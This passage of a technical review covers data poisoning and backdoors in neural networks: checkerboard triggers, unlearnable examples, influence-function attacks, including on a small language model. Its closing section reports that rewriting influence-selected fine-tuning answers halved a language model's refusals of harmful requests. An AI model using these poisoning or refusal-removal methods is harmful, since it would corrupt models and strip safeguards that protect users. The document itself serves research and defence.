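In *Sleeper Agent*, Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) report that the method does not work against networks trained from scratch. They use gradient matching instead, with an attacker's gradient that has to represent triggered images in general rather than one target. Their attack also selects which images to poison. Because the original gradient matching aligned the gradients at only one setting of the parameters, they retrain the surrogate while computing the perturbations. They describe Sleeper Agent as the first hidden-trigger attack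 to work on networks trained from scratch, and they demonstrate it on ImageNet and against victims whose details the attacker does not know.

### A checkerboard

All these attacks require a surrogate and a lengthy optimisation. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, found a trigger that requires neither. They left the poisons' natural features intact and looked for a pattern so unlike anything in natural images that the network would learn it anyway.

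Their measure of distinctiveness compares the shift a pattern causes with the natural variation in the same direction. For a single quantity, it is the squared shift divided by twice the variance. A shift of 10 gives 0.02 if the quantity's standard deviation is 50, and 12.5 if it is 2. The best trigger therefore points in a direction in which natural images hardly vary.

Finding that direction exactly would require image data. Yang and colleagues assume only that neighbouring pixels in natural images tend to be similar, and use the same pattern for all three colours. The problem is then to choose a value $g_i$ between −1 and 1 for each pixel so as to maximise

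$$\lambda \sum_{(i,j) \in E} (g_i - g_j)^2 + \beta \sum_i g_i^2$$

where $E$ contains all pairs of horizontally or vertically adjacent pixels, and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. No squared difference can exceed 4, and no $g_i^2$ can exceed 1. A checkerboard of alternating 1 and −1 reaches both limits everywhere, so it is the best possible pattern whatever the constants are. Only its negative does equally well.

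To make a poison, the attacker adds the checkerboard to a picture of the attacker's class at a strength such as 10 out of 255. On CIFAR-10, 20 such poisons (0.04% of the training set) made the attack succeed 95.7% of the time against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. A single poison gave 74%, or 96% when the attacker made the trigger 1.5 times as strong at test time. The clean network assigned at most 5.2% of triggered pictures to the attacker's class, so the response must come from training on the poisons.

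Yang and colleagues also reran earlier attacks with their own small budgets. The table gives success rates as percentages, with the trigger equally strong in training and testing. CelebA-8 contains photographs of faces, and the ImageNet subset has 100 classes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 20 poisons | CIFAR-100, 50 poisons | CelebA-8, 20 poisons | ImageNet subset, 520 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | 0.6 | 0.2 | 6.1 | 0.1 |
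| Sleeper Agent | 0.7 | 1.0 | 36.1 | 0.0 |
| Best other attack within the same bound | 10.2 | 11.4 | 47.8 | 57.7 |
| Checkerboard | 95.7 | 96.4 | 100.0 | 83.8 |

The comparison shows that the checkerboard needs far fewer poisons, but it is little evidence of how the older attacks perform under the conditions they were designed for. Turner and colleagues, for example, used 75 poisons to get success rates above 50% for half the classes. An attack that edits picture content, with no limit on pixel changes, did better than the checkerboard on the ImageNet subset, at 93.4%.

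Some columns also make the budgets look smaller than they are. The 520 poisons for the ImageNet subset are only 0.4% of the training set but 40% of the attacker's class. With 460 poisons, the success rate was 59%. Transformers, a newer type of network, were harder to poison on CIFAR-10. A small vision transformer trained from scratch responded to the trigger in 36% of cases with 20 poisons and 54% with 100. These transformers also classified clean images less accurately, so they may have learned less overall from a small dataset.

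The checkerboard suggests that a clean-label attack doesn't have to make images hard to classify. The poisons of Turner and colleagues worked because the natural features no longer explained the label, but the network learns the checkerboard even though its poisons are easy to classify without it. This is probably because the network classifies no image confidently early in training, so every feature that goes with the label gains weight, and clean images do little to reduce the weight of a feature that hardly varies among them.

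### Why so few poisons are enough

A theoretical account from the same year, Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, asks how strong a trigger must be when the attacker poisons only a small share $\pi$ of a class. The data in their model form two overlapping clouds of points, one for each class. The attacker shifts a share $\pi$ of one class by a distance $\alpha$ in the trigger's direction and gives these points the other class's label. The classifier is a single artificial neuron,

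$$f(x) = w^\top x + \frac{\beta}{2}(u^\top x)^2 + c$$

where $u$ is the direction of a feature that the neuron can learn.

Without the squared term, the classifier is linear. Training tilts it towards the trigger by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha$, and a triggered test point lies a distance $\alpha$ away in that direction, so the effect on its score grows with $\pi\alpha^2$. With the squared term and a feature aligned with the trigger, $\alpha^2$ replaces $\alpha$ in both factors, so the effect grows with $\pi\alpha^4$. To keep the same success rate with a hundredth of the poisons, the attacker needs a trigger 10 times as strong in the linear case but only about 3.2 times as strong with the squared term. In both cases, accuracy on clean data changes only in proportion to $\pi^2$, which is tiny when $\pi$ is small.

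Seddik and Seddik conclude that the ability to learn features, which makes neural networks useful, also makes them easier to poison. Their experiments on simple image datasets support this, since a weaker trigger was enough to poison networks that learned features, at every share of poisoned data. The exact formulas assume a feature already perfectly aligned with the trigger. When they trained the feature direction as well, its overlap with the trigger was between 60% and 95% of the maximum.

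The poisons in the model also have wrong labels, which only the trigger can explain. The model therefore leaves out the competition with natural features that makes clean-label triggers difficult. The checkerboard results suggest that a similar advantage might exist for clean-label attacks, but the theory does not establish it.

### Data that are easy to fit and useless to learn from

Unlearnable examples are meant to reduce a model's accuracy, whereas a trigger attack should leave it intact. Usually the owner of the images changes each one slightly before publishing it, hoping that if a developer trains a model on them without permission, the model will perform badly on clean images.

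Two methods from 2021 take opposite routes to this goal. Hanxun Huang and colleagues, who are not the team behind MetaPoison, proposed error-minimising noise, which makes the training loss as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i + \delta_i, \theta),\, y_i\big)$$

The owner alternates between training a surrogate on the perturbed images and adjusting the noise to lower its loss further. Fowl and colleagues proposed error-maximising noise, which uses a surrogate with fixed parameters $\theta^*$ and makes its loss as large as possible:

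$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i + \delta_i, \theta^*),\, y_i\big)$$

Error-minimising noise works by making the correct label easy to predict without the content of the picture. If the network can give the correct label a high probability from the noise alone, the gradients become small and training does little to make it use that content. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Priors Backfire* and found that effective noise led to very small changes in the parameters of a network trained from scratch.

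It is less obvious why error-maximising noise should work, since it makes each image harder for the surrogate to classify. Turner and colleagues point out that such perturbations contain features of a wrong class. A network trained on cat images with faint dog features, correctly labelled "cat", can learn to treat those features as signs of a cat. It would then misclassify real dogs.

In both cases, the noise acts as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data and is easier to learn than the content of the images. Yu and colleagues tested this idea by adding artificial patterns that a linear classifier can separate by class and that are made without optimising anything on a network. Huang, Styborski and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack*, repeated the test on CIFAR-10. When every training image had such a pattern, a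 ResNet-18 classified 21.5% of clean test images correctly, compared with 93.9% after training on clean data. Changing a single pixel in the same way in every image of a class, for each class, lowered accuracy to 27.2%.

A linear detector can easily separate a pattern that people can hardly see. For example, a fixed pattern might add or subtract 8, with signs chosen at random, at each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. The detector adds up the image's values after multiplying each by the pattern's sign at that position. The pattern contributes 8 × 3,072, or 24,576, to this sum. A picture whose values typically differ from the average by 50 contributes only about 50 × √3,072, or 2,800, because its positive and negative terms mostly cancel. The pattern therefore contributes almost nine times as much as the picture.

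In the same tests, error-minimising noise lowered accuracy to 32.5% and error-maximising noise lowered it to 12.5%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Li and colleagues measured 16.4% for error-minimising noise on the same type of network, so the figure depends on the set-up. On 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy fell from 77.7% with clean training data to 6.3% and 8.2%. However, Huang, Styborski and colleagues perturbed only a fifth of that dataset for these two methods, to save computing time. If the networks trained on that fifth alone, the smaller training set may explain some of the drop.

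### When some of the data stay clean

An owner who perturbs an entire training set has a lot of influence over the network, but developers usually combine data from many sources. Huang, Styborski and colleagues perturbed randomly chosen fractions of CIFAR-10 and left the other images clean. The table shows percentage accuracy on clean test images. The last row is for training on the clean images alone.

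| Training data | 20% perturbed | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images and error-minimising noise | 94.0 | 92.7 | 90.7 | 85.8 | 32.5 |
| Clean images and error-maximising noise | 92.6 | 91.2 | 90.7 | 88.1 | 12.5 |
| Clean images only | 92.4 | 91.7 | 87.8 | 77.4 | – |

Most of the effect disappears once a fifth of the images are clean. Huang, Styborski and colleagues argue that the noise still works, since training on the clean images alone gives similar accuracy. That is true when the perturbed share is small, but when 80% of the images were perturbed, adding them to the clean ones raised accuracy from 77.4% to between 85.8% and 88.1%. The network therefore learned something useful from the supposedly unlearnable images, and an owner who wanted to deny the developer any benefit would have done better to withhold them.

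Because the perturbed images were selected at random, every class still had clean examples from which the network could learn what the class looks like. Someone who perturbs every picture of a particular person or object leaves no such examples, and the overall accuracy in this table does not show how well that would work.

Simple image processing can also remove almost all of the owner's protection. When Huang, Styborski and colleagues converted the fully perturbed images to greyscale and compressed them heavily, accuracy rose to 82.1% for error-minimising noise and 81.1% for error-maximising noise, compared with 82.4% for clean images processed the same way. Their own method, which filters each class of images slightly differently, held accuracy to 29.4% under this treatment.

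### Pretrained networks

Most of these tests used networks trained from scratch. Li and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet and found that the noise lost much of its effect. With error-minimising noise on all of CIFAR-10, a pretrained ResNet-18 reached 61.8% accuracy, compared with 16.4% when trained from scratch and 84.1% for a pretrained network on clean data. On CIFAR-100, the noise made practically no difference, with 55.5% accuracy after training on perturbed data and 55.7% after training on clean data. They tested six earlier methods, not including the original error-maximising noise, and only one kept this network's CIFAR-10 accuracy below 50%.

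Their explanation is that a pretrained network already has features that describe image content, so it can connect content with labels before it comes to rely on the noise. To check this, they replaced the pretrained layers one by one with randomly initialised ones. Accuracy fell with each replacement, as expected if the protection depends on the network starting with few learned features.

Using a pretrained surrogate to compute the noise did not solve the problem. Error-minimising noise made this way still left accuracy at 59.8%. Li and colleagues therefore changed the objective. Their method, BAIT, gives each class $i$ its own noise $\delta^i$ and solves a bilevel problem:

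$$\min_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}\, \mathcal{L}\big(F(x^i + \delta^j, \theta),\, y^j\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\, \mathcal{L}\big(F(x^i + \delta^i, \theta),\, y^i\big), \qquad i \ne j$$

On the right, the surrogate trains on ordinary pairs, in which each picture has its own class's noise and its correct label. On the left, the owner adds the noise of class $j$ to a picture of class $i$ and adjusts the noise until the surrogate classifies the picture as $j$. The noise must therefore be strong enough to override the picture's content. The owner uses these mismatched pairs only to compute the noise, so the labels in the published dataset remain correct.

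Like MetaPoison, BAIT approximates the inner problem by looking ahead, here by one training step. It starts with the most plausible wrong class according to the surrogate, then uses random wrong classes and finally the least plausible one. With this sequence, the pretrained ResNet-18 reached 14.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 20.8% on CIFAR-100, compared with 23.7% and 35.8% when BAIT used only the most plausible wrong classes.

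BAIT restores the protection in these experiments, but it may be fragile. Moderate compression hardly affected it, while the strongest compression raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 68.1%, compared with 74.0% for clean images compressed the same way. BAIT also adds the same noise to every image in a class. Huang, Styborski and colleagues excluded such noise from their comparison because averaging a class's images reveals it, which makes it relatively easy to remove.

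### Artists and data owners

Artists similarly want to protect their work, but from models that generate images. Shan and colleagues developed Glaze (2023) to stop text-to-image models from imitating an artist's style, and Nightshade (2024) to poison such models' responses to particular prompts. According to Huang, Styborski and colleagues, this work found that individuals can protect their own pictures even when most artworks in the training data are unprotected.

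This is a claim by the tools' makers, and the experiments with classifiers can neither confirm nor refute it. An artist who alters every published picture leaves few clean examples of their style, so the table of mixed datasets above may understate the protection. But the model's developer can process the pictures before training and usually starts from a network already trained on many images. Both steps weakened the protection of the older methods for classifiers. The artist also has to choose the perturbation first and cannot change copies others have already downloaded.

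Trigger attacks can also help protect datasets. An owner can plant a harmless trigger in a dataset and later test whether someone else's model responds to it. A response would be evidence that the model was trained on the dataset.

Protective poisoning could lead authorised users to train on altered images without knowing it. Zhu, Yu and Gao propose a watermark that these users can detect with a secret key. In their example, a company publishes unlearnable video frames for research on self-driving cars. A laboratory that registers with the company receives the key and software that removes the noise, while an unregistered user has only the perturbed frames.

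The detector multiplies each pixel value by the matching entry of the key and adds up the results. As with the random patterns above, an ordinary image's contributions mostly cancel, while the watermark's all add up. Let $d$ be the number of values in an image, $q$ the number that carry the watermark, and $\varepsilon_w$ the size of the change on a scale from 0 to 1. If someone adds the watermark after the poisoning, a watermarked image scores higher than a clean one with a probability of at least $1 - 2\omega$, provided that

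$$q > \frac{1}{\varepsilon_w}\sqrt{2d \ln\frac{1}{\omega}}$$

If the owner creates both together and keeps them on separate pixel values, the condition is $q > (2/\varepsilon_w^2)\ln(1/\omega)$.

With a change of 8 out of 255 and a probability of 98%, the first formula requires the watermark to cover about 37,500 of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image, and the second requires about 9,400. For a CIFAR-10 image, both formulas require more values than the image contains, so the guarantee does not apply at this strength. A shorter watermark might still work in practice, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

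A longer watermark is easier to detect, but if the owner creates the watermark and the poison together, a longer watermark leaves fewer values for the poison. Zhu, Yu and Gao show that the poison keeps its effect as long as the watermark's length grows no faster than $\sqrt{d}$ divided by the poison's perturbation bound. These guarantees cover whether the watermark can be detected and how it affects the poison. They do not make the noise harder to remove, so an unregistered user who compresses the frames or starts from a pretrained network may still be able to learn from them.

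## What do crafted perturbations reveal about how data shape behaviour?

If a network classifies a photograph of a car as a ship, its developers may want to know which training examples caused the mistake. Researchers call this problem attribution. An attacker has a problem of control and must find a change to the data that would cause the mistake. Influence functions apply to both problems because they estimate, without retraining, how a change to one training example affects a model. The evidence is mixed on whether producing a behaviour by editing the data explains where that behaviour comes from.

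Attribution is easiest to judge when researchers have created the cause themselves. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to predict which diabetic patients would soon return to hospital. Their data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. They deleted 20 of the 21 who had not, and the classifier then made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. For one of these predictions, they estimated the influence of every training example. The four remaining children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. Inspecting the classifier's weights would not have exposed the problem, since 14 of its 127 features had a larger weight than the one that marked a patient as a child.

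### How far does one altered example move a model?

The derivation starts from parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ training examples. Let $z = (x, y)$ be one of these examples and $z_\delta = (x + \delta, y)$ the same example after a perturbation, with its label unchanged. Koh and Liang gradually shift a weight $\tau$ from the original to the altered version:

$$\hat\theta(\tau) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}(z_i, \theta) + \tau\, \mathcal{L}(z_\delta, \theta) - \tau\, \mathcal{L}(z, \theta)$$

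At $\tau = 0$ this is ordinary training, and at $\tau = 1/n$ the altered example has completely replaced the original. The gradient must stay zero as $\tau$ grows. Differentiating this condition with respect to $\tau$, at $\tau = 0$, gives

$$H \, \frac{d\hat\theta}{d\tau} + \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_\delta, \hat\theta) - \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z, \hat\theta) = 0$$

where $H$, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures curvature, meaning how fast the slope changes as the parameters move. Solving for the derivative and multiplying by $1/n$ gives the estimated change in the parameters:

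$$\Delta\hat\theta \;\approx\; -\frac{1}{n} H^{-1}\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_\delta, \hat\theta) - \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z, \hat\theta)\big) \;\approx\; -\frac{1}{n} H^{-1}\big[\nabla_x \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z, \hat\theta)\big]\,\delta$$

The matrix in square brackets has a row for each parameter and a column for each pixel. Each entry is the rate at which that parameter's slope changes with that pixel. The last step is accurate only for small $\delta$.

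The formula can be checked on a model that learns the mean of $n$ numbers. The model has one parameter $\theta$ and the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$ for each number $x$. The slope of the loss is $\theta - x$, so the curvature is 1, and raising $x$ by one unit lowers the slope by 1. If one number rises by $d$, the formula predicts that $\theta$ changes by $-\frac{1}{n} \cdot 1 \cdot (-1) \cdot d = d/n$, which is exactly how much the mean changes. For example, the mean of 2, 4 and 9 is 5, and raising the 9 to 12 raises the mean by 3/3, to 6. Koh and Liang print one intermediate step with an extra minus sign, which would lower the mean to 4 instead, but the formulas they use afterwards are correct.

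The estimate is exact for the mean because the curvature of the loss does not depend on the data, but in most models it does. Suppose a model predicts $\theta x$ with the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta x - y)^2$ and has two training examples, both with the input 1, labelled 1 and 0. Training settles at $\theta = 0.5$. For the example labelled 1, the slope of the loss with respect to $\theta$ is $(\theta x - 1)x$. Its rate of change with $x$ is zero at this point, so the linear formula predicts that altering that input has no effect. But doubling the input moves $\theta$ to 0.4. The version that uses the full difference of gradients overshoots and predicts 0.25. Influence functions describe small changes, so finding the effect of larger ones requires retraining.

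To get from parameters to behaviour, let $f(\theta)$ measure the behaviour, for example as the log-probability that the model gives the target the attacker's label. The chain rule then gives two formulas:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla_\theta f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z, \hat\theta), \qquad \Delta f \approx g^\top \delta \;\;\text{with}\;\; g = -\frac{1}{n}\big[\nabla_x \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z, \hat\theta)\big]^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta f(\hat\theta)$$

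The score $\mathcal{I}_f(z)$, used for attribution, is a single number for each training example: the rate at which $f$ rises as that example gains weight. The vector $g$, used for control, has one entry for each pixel of one example, and the sign of each entry gives the direction in which to change that pixel. Both formulas contain $H^{-1}\nabla_\theta f$, so computing this product for one purpose completes most of the computation needed for the other.

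Without the factor $H^{-1}$, the score would be minus the inner product of the two gradients, the quantity on which gradient matching is based. The curvature accounts for how much moving the parameters raises the loss on the other training examples. If the curvature is 100 along one parameter and 1 along another, the same push moves the second parameter 100 times as far, because moving it raises that loss less. When Koh and Liang left $H^{-1}$ out in a test with handwritten ones and sevens, every training image with the test image's label appeared helpful and every other image appeared harmful. When they included it, many of the harmful images had the same label as the test image.

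They also checked the scores by retraining the models. For a linear classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted effects of removing single examples closely matched the actual effects. For a small neural network with 2,616 parameters that had not fully converged, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.86 over the 100 most influential examples.

### One photograph that changes another

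Koh and Liang applied the second formula to the frozen dog-and-fish classifier that Shafahi and colleagues later attacked. In each of 100 rounds, they computed $g$ for a training image, moved its pixels a fixed step in the direction that raised the target's loss, and retrained the last layer. The clean model had classified 591 of 600 test images correctly, and Koh and Liang attacked each of those 591 separately. Altering one of the 1,800 training images changed the model's answer for 335 targets (57%). Altering two changed it for 77%, and altering ten changed it for all but one.

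The perturbations were so small that rounding the pixel values to whole numbers between 0 and 255 erased them. Ordinary image files store whole numbers, so saving a poisoned image would have restored the original photograph. The experiment therefore shows how sensitive the model was, but an attacker could not have carried it out by posting pictures online.

The same changes were large in feature space. The pixel values moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class, while the features moved by about the full equivalent distance in feature space. According to Koh and Liang, the attack pushes the example in a direction in which the other images vary little, and the model overfits in that direction. Shafahi and colleagues later observed the same weakness as a rotation of the class boundary.

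Altering a single training image also changed the model's predictions for 16 of 30 photographs of one researcher's dog. The image showed both a dog and a fish, and the model gave its label a probability of only 77%, compared with at least 90% for every other training image. An example with a high loss has a large gradient, which tends to give it a large influence score and also makes it a good one to alter, so attribution methods can identify the same example that an attacker would choose.

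### Editing a hundred images at once

Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *Infusion*, turned this demonstration into a general method for many examples and for networks in which every layer trains. It has four steps:

1. Train a model and choose the measurement $f$, such as the log-probability of the attacker's class for one test image.
2. Estimate the influence of every training example on $f$ and select the 100 examples with the most negative scores.
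3. Change the pixels of these examples in small steps along $g$ and clip the changes to the perturbation bound, a procedure called projected gradient descent.
4. Go back to a copy of the model saved late in training, and finish the training with the altered examples in place of the originals.

The labels stay the same, which makes this a clean-label attack on image classifiers, at least if the perturbations remain hard to see.

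The curvature matrix is again the main obstacle, partly because of its size. If training stops short of a minimum, the loss may also curve downwards in some directions, and the formula then no longer describes how a minimum moves. Rosser and colleagues replace the matrix with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which never has negative curvature, and add a small constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction so that the matrix can be inverted. They then approximate the result with a method called EK-FAC.

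Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, explain that EK-FAC builds two small matrices for each layer, one from how the layer's inputs vary together and one from how the gradients at its outputs vary together. These matrices define a set of directions in the layer's parameter space, and EK-FAC uses the average squared gradient along each direction as the curvature there. To multiply a vector by the inverse, it expresses the vector in these directions, divides each component by its curvature plus $\lambda$, and converts the result back. Zhu and Cangelosi conclude that EK-FAC has a much smaller error than an older iterative method for large models. Their calculation assumes that EK-FAC finds the exact directions and gets only the curvatures wrong, so it probably understates EK-FAC's error.

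How Infusion selects the examples is not entirely clear. Rosser and colleagues describe them as those whose removal would help the attacker most, but under their printed formula, the most negative scores belong to examples that already help the attacker. The selection matters either way, because altering 100 random examples, or those with the most positive scores, had a much weaker effect.

For the main experiment, they trained a small ResNet on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images for ten epochs. They altered 100 of these images (0.2%) in 50 steps and repeated the last epoch with the altered images in place. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the stated bound of 1.0 hardly limits the changes, and the number of steps set the real limit. If each step changes a pixel by at most 0.001, fifty steps change it by at most 0.05, or about 13 on the scale of 0 to 255.

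The experiment paired each of 200 test images with all ten classes, for a total of 2,000 trials. The chosen class became more probable in every trial, by an average of 23 percentage points with a standard deviation of 28 points. It was the model's first choice in 37% of trials, up from 10% before the attack. The starting figure was 10% because a classifier always ranks one of the ten classes first, usually the image's own, so the chosen class was already first in one of every ten pairs. Of the other 1,800 pairs, the attack moved the chosen class into first place in 547, a success rate of 30%.

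This 30% is the figure to compare with the earlier attacks, since raising a probability slightly is far easier than changing an answer. Gradient matching reached about 90% on CIFAR-10 with more than four times the budget, and its victims were trained from scratch. Infusion computes its perturbations for known weights, and its victim starts from nearly the same weights, much as in the fine-tuning experiments of Shafahi and colleagues.

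### Compared with simply inserting the answer

Rosser and colleagues compared Infusion with three alternatives, in 50 trials each. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect, so the computed directions matter. Replacing the most influential training image with a copy of the target, labelled as the attacker's class, was substantially less effective than Infusion. Replacing all 100 selected images with such copies was more effective overall, although Infusion came close in some trials.

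The comparison with a single copy was uneven, because that method altered one image and Infusion altered 100. When both altered the same number of images, plain mislabelling worked better. Infusion's advantage is that it leaves every label correct.

The perturbations carried over only weakly to a different architecture. The researchers computed them on the ResNet and on a simpler convolutional network, then tested both sets on both networks with three images for each pair of classes. Poisons from the simpler network generally worked better on the ResNet than the ResNet's poisons did on the simpler network. For some pairs, the target's probability rose by 0.2 to 0.5 on the network the attacker had not used, while random noise raised it by at most 0.1. But the reported results are the best change for each pair, so a typical image would have shown less.

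The attack also generally weakened when the victim trained on the altered data for longer. Rosser and colleagues tested this by starting the retraining at different points, from the ninth epoch back to the beginning. They attribute the weakening to their estimate, which holds near the parameters at which they computed it, because longer training gives the network more chances to move away from those parameters. They conclude that there is no good evidence that such attacks would survive the full training of a large model. Gradient matching does not depend on such a short retraining, so the weakening is a limit of Infusion's local estimates.

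### What a cipher experiment can expose

The attack's failures can also be informative if researchers understand the task well enough to interpret them. Rosser and colleagues therefore used Caesar ciphers, which shift every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 1 turns "abba" into "bccb". They trained a transformer with 4.8 million parameters on 30,000 examples, each consisting of a shift, a text and its encrypted version. They used the attack to try to make the model apply one shift when the prompt stated another.

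The researchers altered 100 examples, or 0.33% of the training data, although the paper gives the figure as 0.03%. Letters cannot change by small amounts, so they perturbed the vectors of numbers that represent the letters inside the model. The resulting poisons do not correspond to any written text. The researchers acknowledge that a real attacker could not do this, but it lets them study what the model responds to.

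In one example with an alphabet of 29 symbols, the prompt stated a shift of 16 and the attack aimed for a shift of 9. The log-probability of the answer for a shift of 9 rose by 2.24 relative to the correct answer, more than for any other shift. If these are natural logarithms, its probability relative to the correct answer's rose about ninefold. The model still gave the correct answer with high confidence, because the target answer had started with a very low probability.

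Success also depended on the arithmetic of the alphabet. Earlier research had found that transformers often learn this kind of addition by placing the symbols around a circle, so that a shift becomes a rotation. A model can use several circles at once, each with a frequency $k$, the number of times the alphabet winds around it. With $N$ symbols, an answer that is wrong by $\Delta$ places gets a score from each circle proportional to

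$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k \Delta}{N}\right)$$

The correct answer has $\Delta = 0$ and gets the full score of 1 from every circle. With 26 letters and $k = 13$, the formula becomes $\cos(\pi\Delta)$, which also equals 1 whenever $\Delta$ is even. This circle therefore gives nearly half of the wrong answers the full score, so the model has to rule them out with other circles. With 29 symbols, a prime number, the highest score any circle can give a wrong answer is $\cos(2\pi/29)$, or about 0.98.

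Rosser and colleagues tried the attack on all 1,517 pairs of stated and intended shifts across both alphabets. With 26 letters, the attack worked better when the two shifts differed by an even number than when the difference shared no factor with 26. With 29 symbols, where no difference shares a factor with 29, it was less successful throughout. This pattern fits the theory that the attack exploits circles on which the two shifts look alike.

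Other evidence fits the theory less well. With 26 letters, the stated shifts 11, 17 and 21 resisted the attack, and the researchers note that none of them shares a factor with 26. On a circle, only the difference between two shifts should matter, so the theory does not predict that particular stated shifts would resist. The comparison also rests on only two alphabets, and the researchers inferred the circles from the pattern of the model's losses. Examining the model's internal activations directly would be a stronger test.

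They also found that the attack mostly amplified what the model already did. The lower the model's loss on a wrong shift before the attack, the further the loss tended to fall, with a correlation of 0.36 for the alphabet of 26 and 0.65 for the alphabet of 29. The model's prior tendency therefore helps to predict where the attack works, but it accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the first case and 42% in the second.

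### A small language model

For their last experiment, they trained a language model with about 8 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of 2.12 million simple children's stories. They wanted it to predict one animal where another was correct, such as "cat" instead of "bee". They measured the log-probability of the intended animal minus that of the correct one, summed over every place the correct animal appears in a set of held-out stories.

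To search over real words, they let each position in a story hold a mixture of all 50,257 entries in the model's vocabulary, adjusted the mixtures by gradient steps, and then kept the entry with the most weight at each position. This changed about 19 entries in each story, or a tenth of its length. They altered 100 of the last 64,000 stories in the training run and repeated that part of the training.

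The measurement rose in most of the 90 trials with two different animals, and the intended animal gained more probability than the eight uninvolved ones. But the intended animal overtook the correct one at only about 0.1% of the positions. Rosser and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the larger model, the smaller share of altered data, less accurate influence estimates and the restriction to whole words. They varied all of these together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. An attribution score can also serve as the reward for a model that learns to write training examples.

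### From control to explanation

Infusion gives some support to the underlying estimates. The estimates were used to predict which direction of change would raise a class's probability, and the probability rose in all 2,000 trials, while equally large random changes had almost no effect. A method that had misidentified how the data affect the model would be very unlikely to achieve this. However, the trials tested a brief retraining from a known point and did not test any explanation of how the original model came to behave as it did.

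For deep networks, influence estimates can differ considerably from the actual effect of removing an example and retraining, and Zhu and Cangelosi report that the two often disagree. The influence formula assumes that training ends at a single minimum, which shifts slightly when the data change, but training a deep network can end at many different points. According to the review, the estimates may still correlate with the proximal Bregman response function, which is roughly how the network would respond to a change in the data if it had to stay close to its present state. Rosser and colleagues adopt this interpretation, which is also consistent with their attack fading over longer retraining.

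Even perfect estimates of how changes to the data affect behaviour would not explain the original behaviour. For example, the mean of 2, 4 and 9 is 5. Raising the 2 by 3 lifts the mean to 6, but so does raising the 9 by 3, or raising all three numbers by 1. The effect of each change can be calculated exactly, but none of the changes explains why the mean was 5, which depended on all three numbers. A neural network has far more inputs that an attacker can change, so there are many more ways to reach the same result.

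An experiment in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) separates attribution from control more directly. The researchers fine-tuned four open language models on instructions and answers, and studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used influence functions to rank the training examples and took 2.5% of the data from each end of the ranking. They call the examples at one end supposedly helpful, because their existing answers should encourage abstention, and those at the other end supposedly harmful, because their answers should discourage it.

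They first deleted these examples or doubled their weight. Influence scores are supposed to predict the effects of such changes. The actual effects were weak and unstable, and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Trying other weights did not produce a consistent relationship between weight and effect.

They then kept the instructions and replaced the answers with abstentions. Every run started from the same base model and used the same order of training data. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained.

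| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Supposedly helpful examples rewritten | Supposedly harmful examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

In all four models, rewriting answers worked better on examples from either end of the ranking than on random ones. Some of the gain came from the models abstaining too often. In each model's most effective condition, the share of abstentions that were justified fell by 5 to 11 percentage points. Rewriting answers in the opposite direction made the models abstain less.

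The effect of the rewritten answers is unsurprising, since they explicitly demonstrate the desired behaviour. The comparison with random examples is more informative because those received the same kind of answers. For one of the models, Luo and colleagues also tried other ways of selecting examples, including the inner product of gradients without the curvature matrix. Influence scores gave the largest and most lasting effects. The scores therefore identified good examples to rewrite, even though deleting the same examples changed little.

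Deleting the supposedly harmful examples did not reliably make the models abstain more, as it should have if those examples were the main reason the models failed to abstain. One possible explanation is that many examples teach the same lesson, so removing a few makes little difference even if each contributes to the behaviour. Another is that the scores simply pick out examples on a relevant subject whose answers leave room for change. Luo and colleagues found some support for the second explanation. According to a classifier trained on the model's internal activations, examples from both ends of the ranking were more closely related to unanswerable questions than the average example. Selecting examples by that classifier alone worked less well when the new answers encouraged abstention, probably because many of the selected examples already had suitable answers.

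They repeated the comparison for refusals of harmful requests in OLMo2-7B, with broadly similar results. The original model scored 84.1% on HarmBench, a standard test of such refusals. Rewriting examples thought to support refusal so that they encouraged compliance lowered the score to 41.6%, while rewriting random examples in the same way lowered it to 63.1%. Deleting the supposedly helpful examples left it at 82.5%. On another test, rewriting the helpful examples was barely more effective than rewriting random ones, lowering the score from 79.2% to 33.4% rather than 34.6%.

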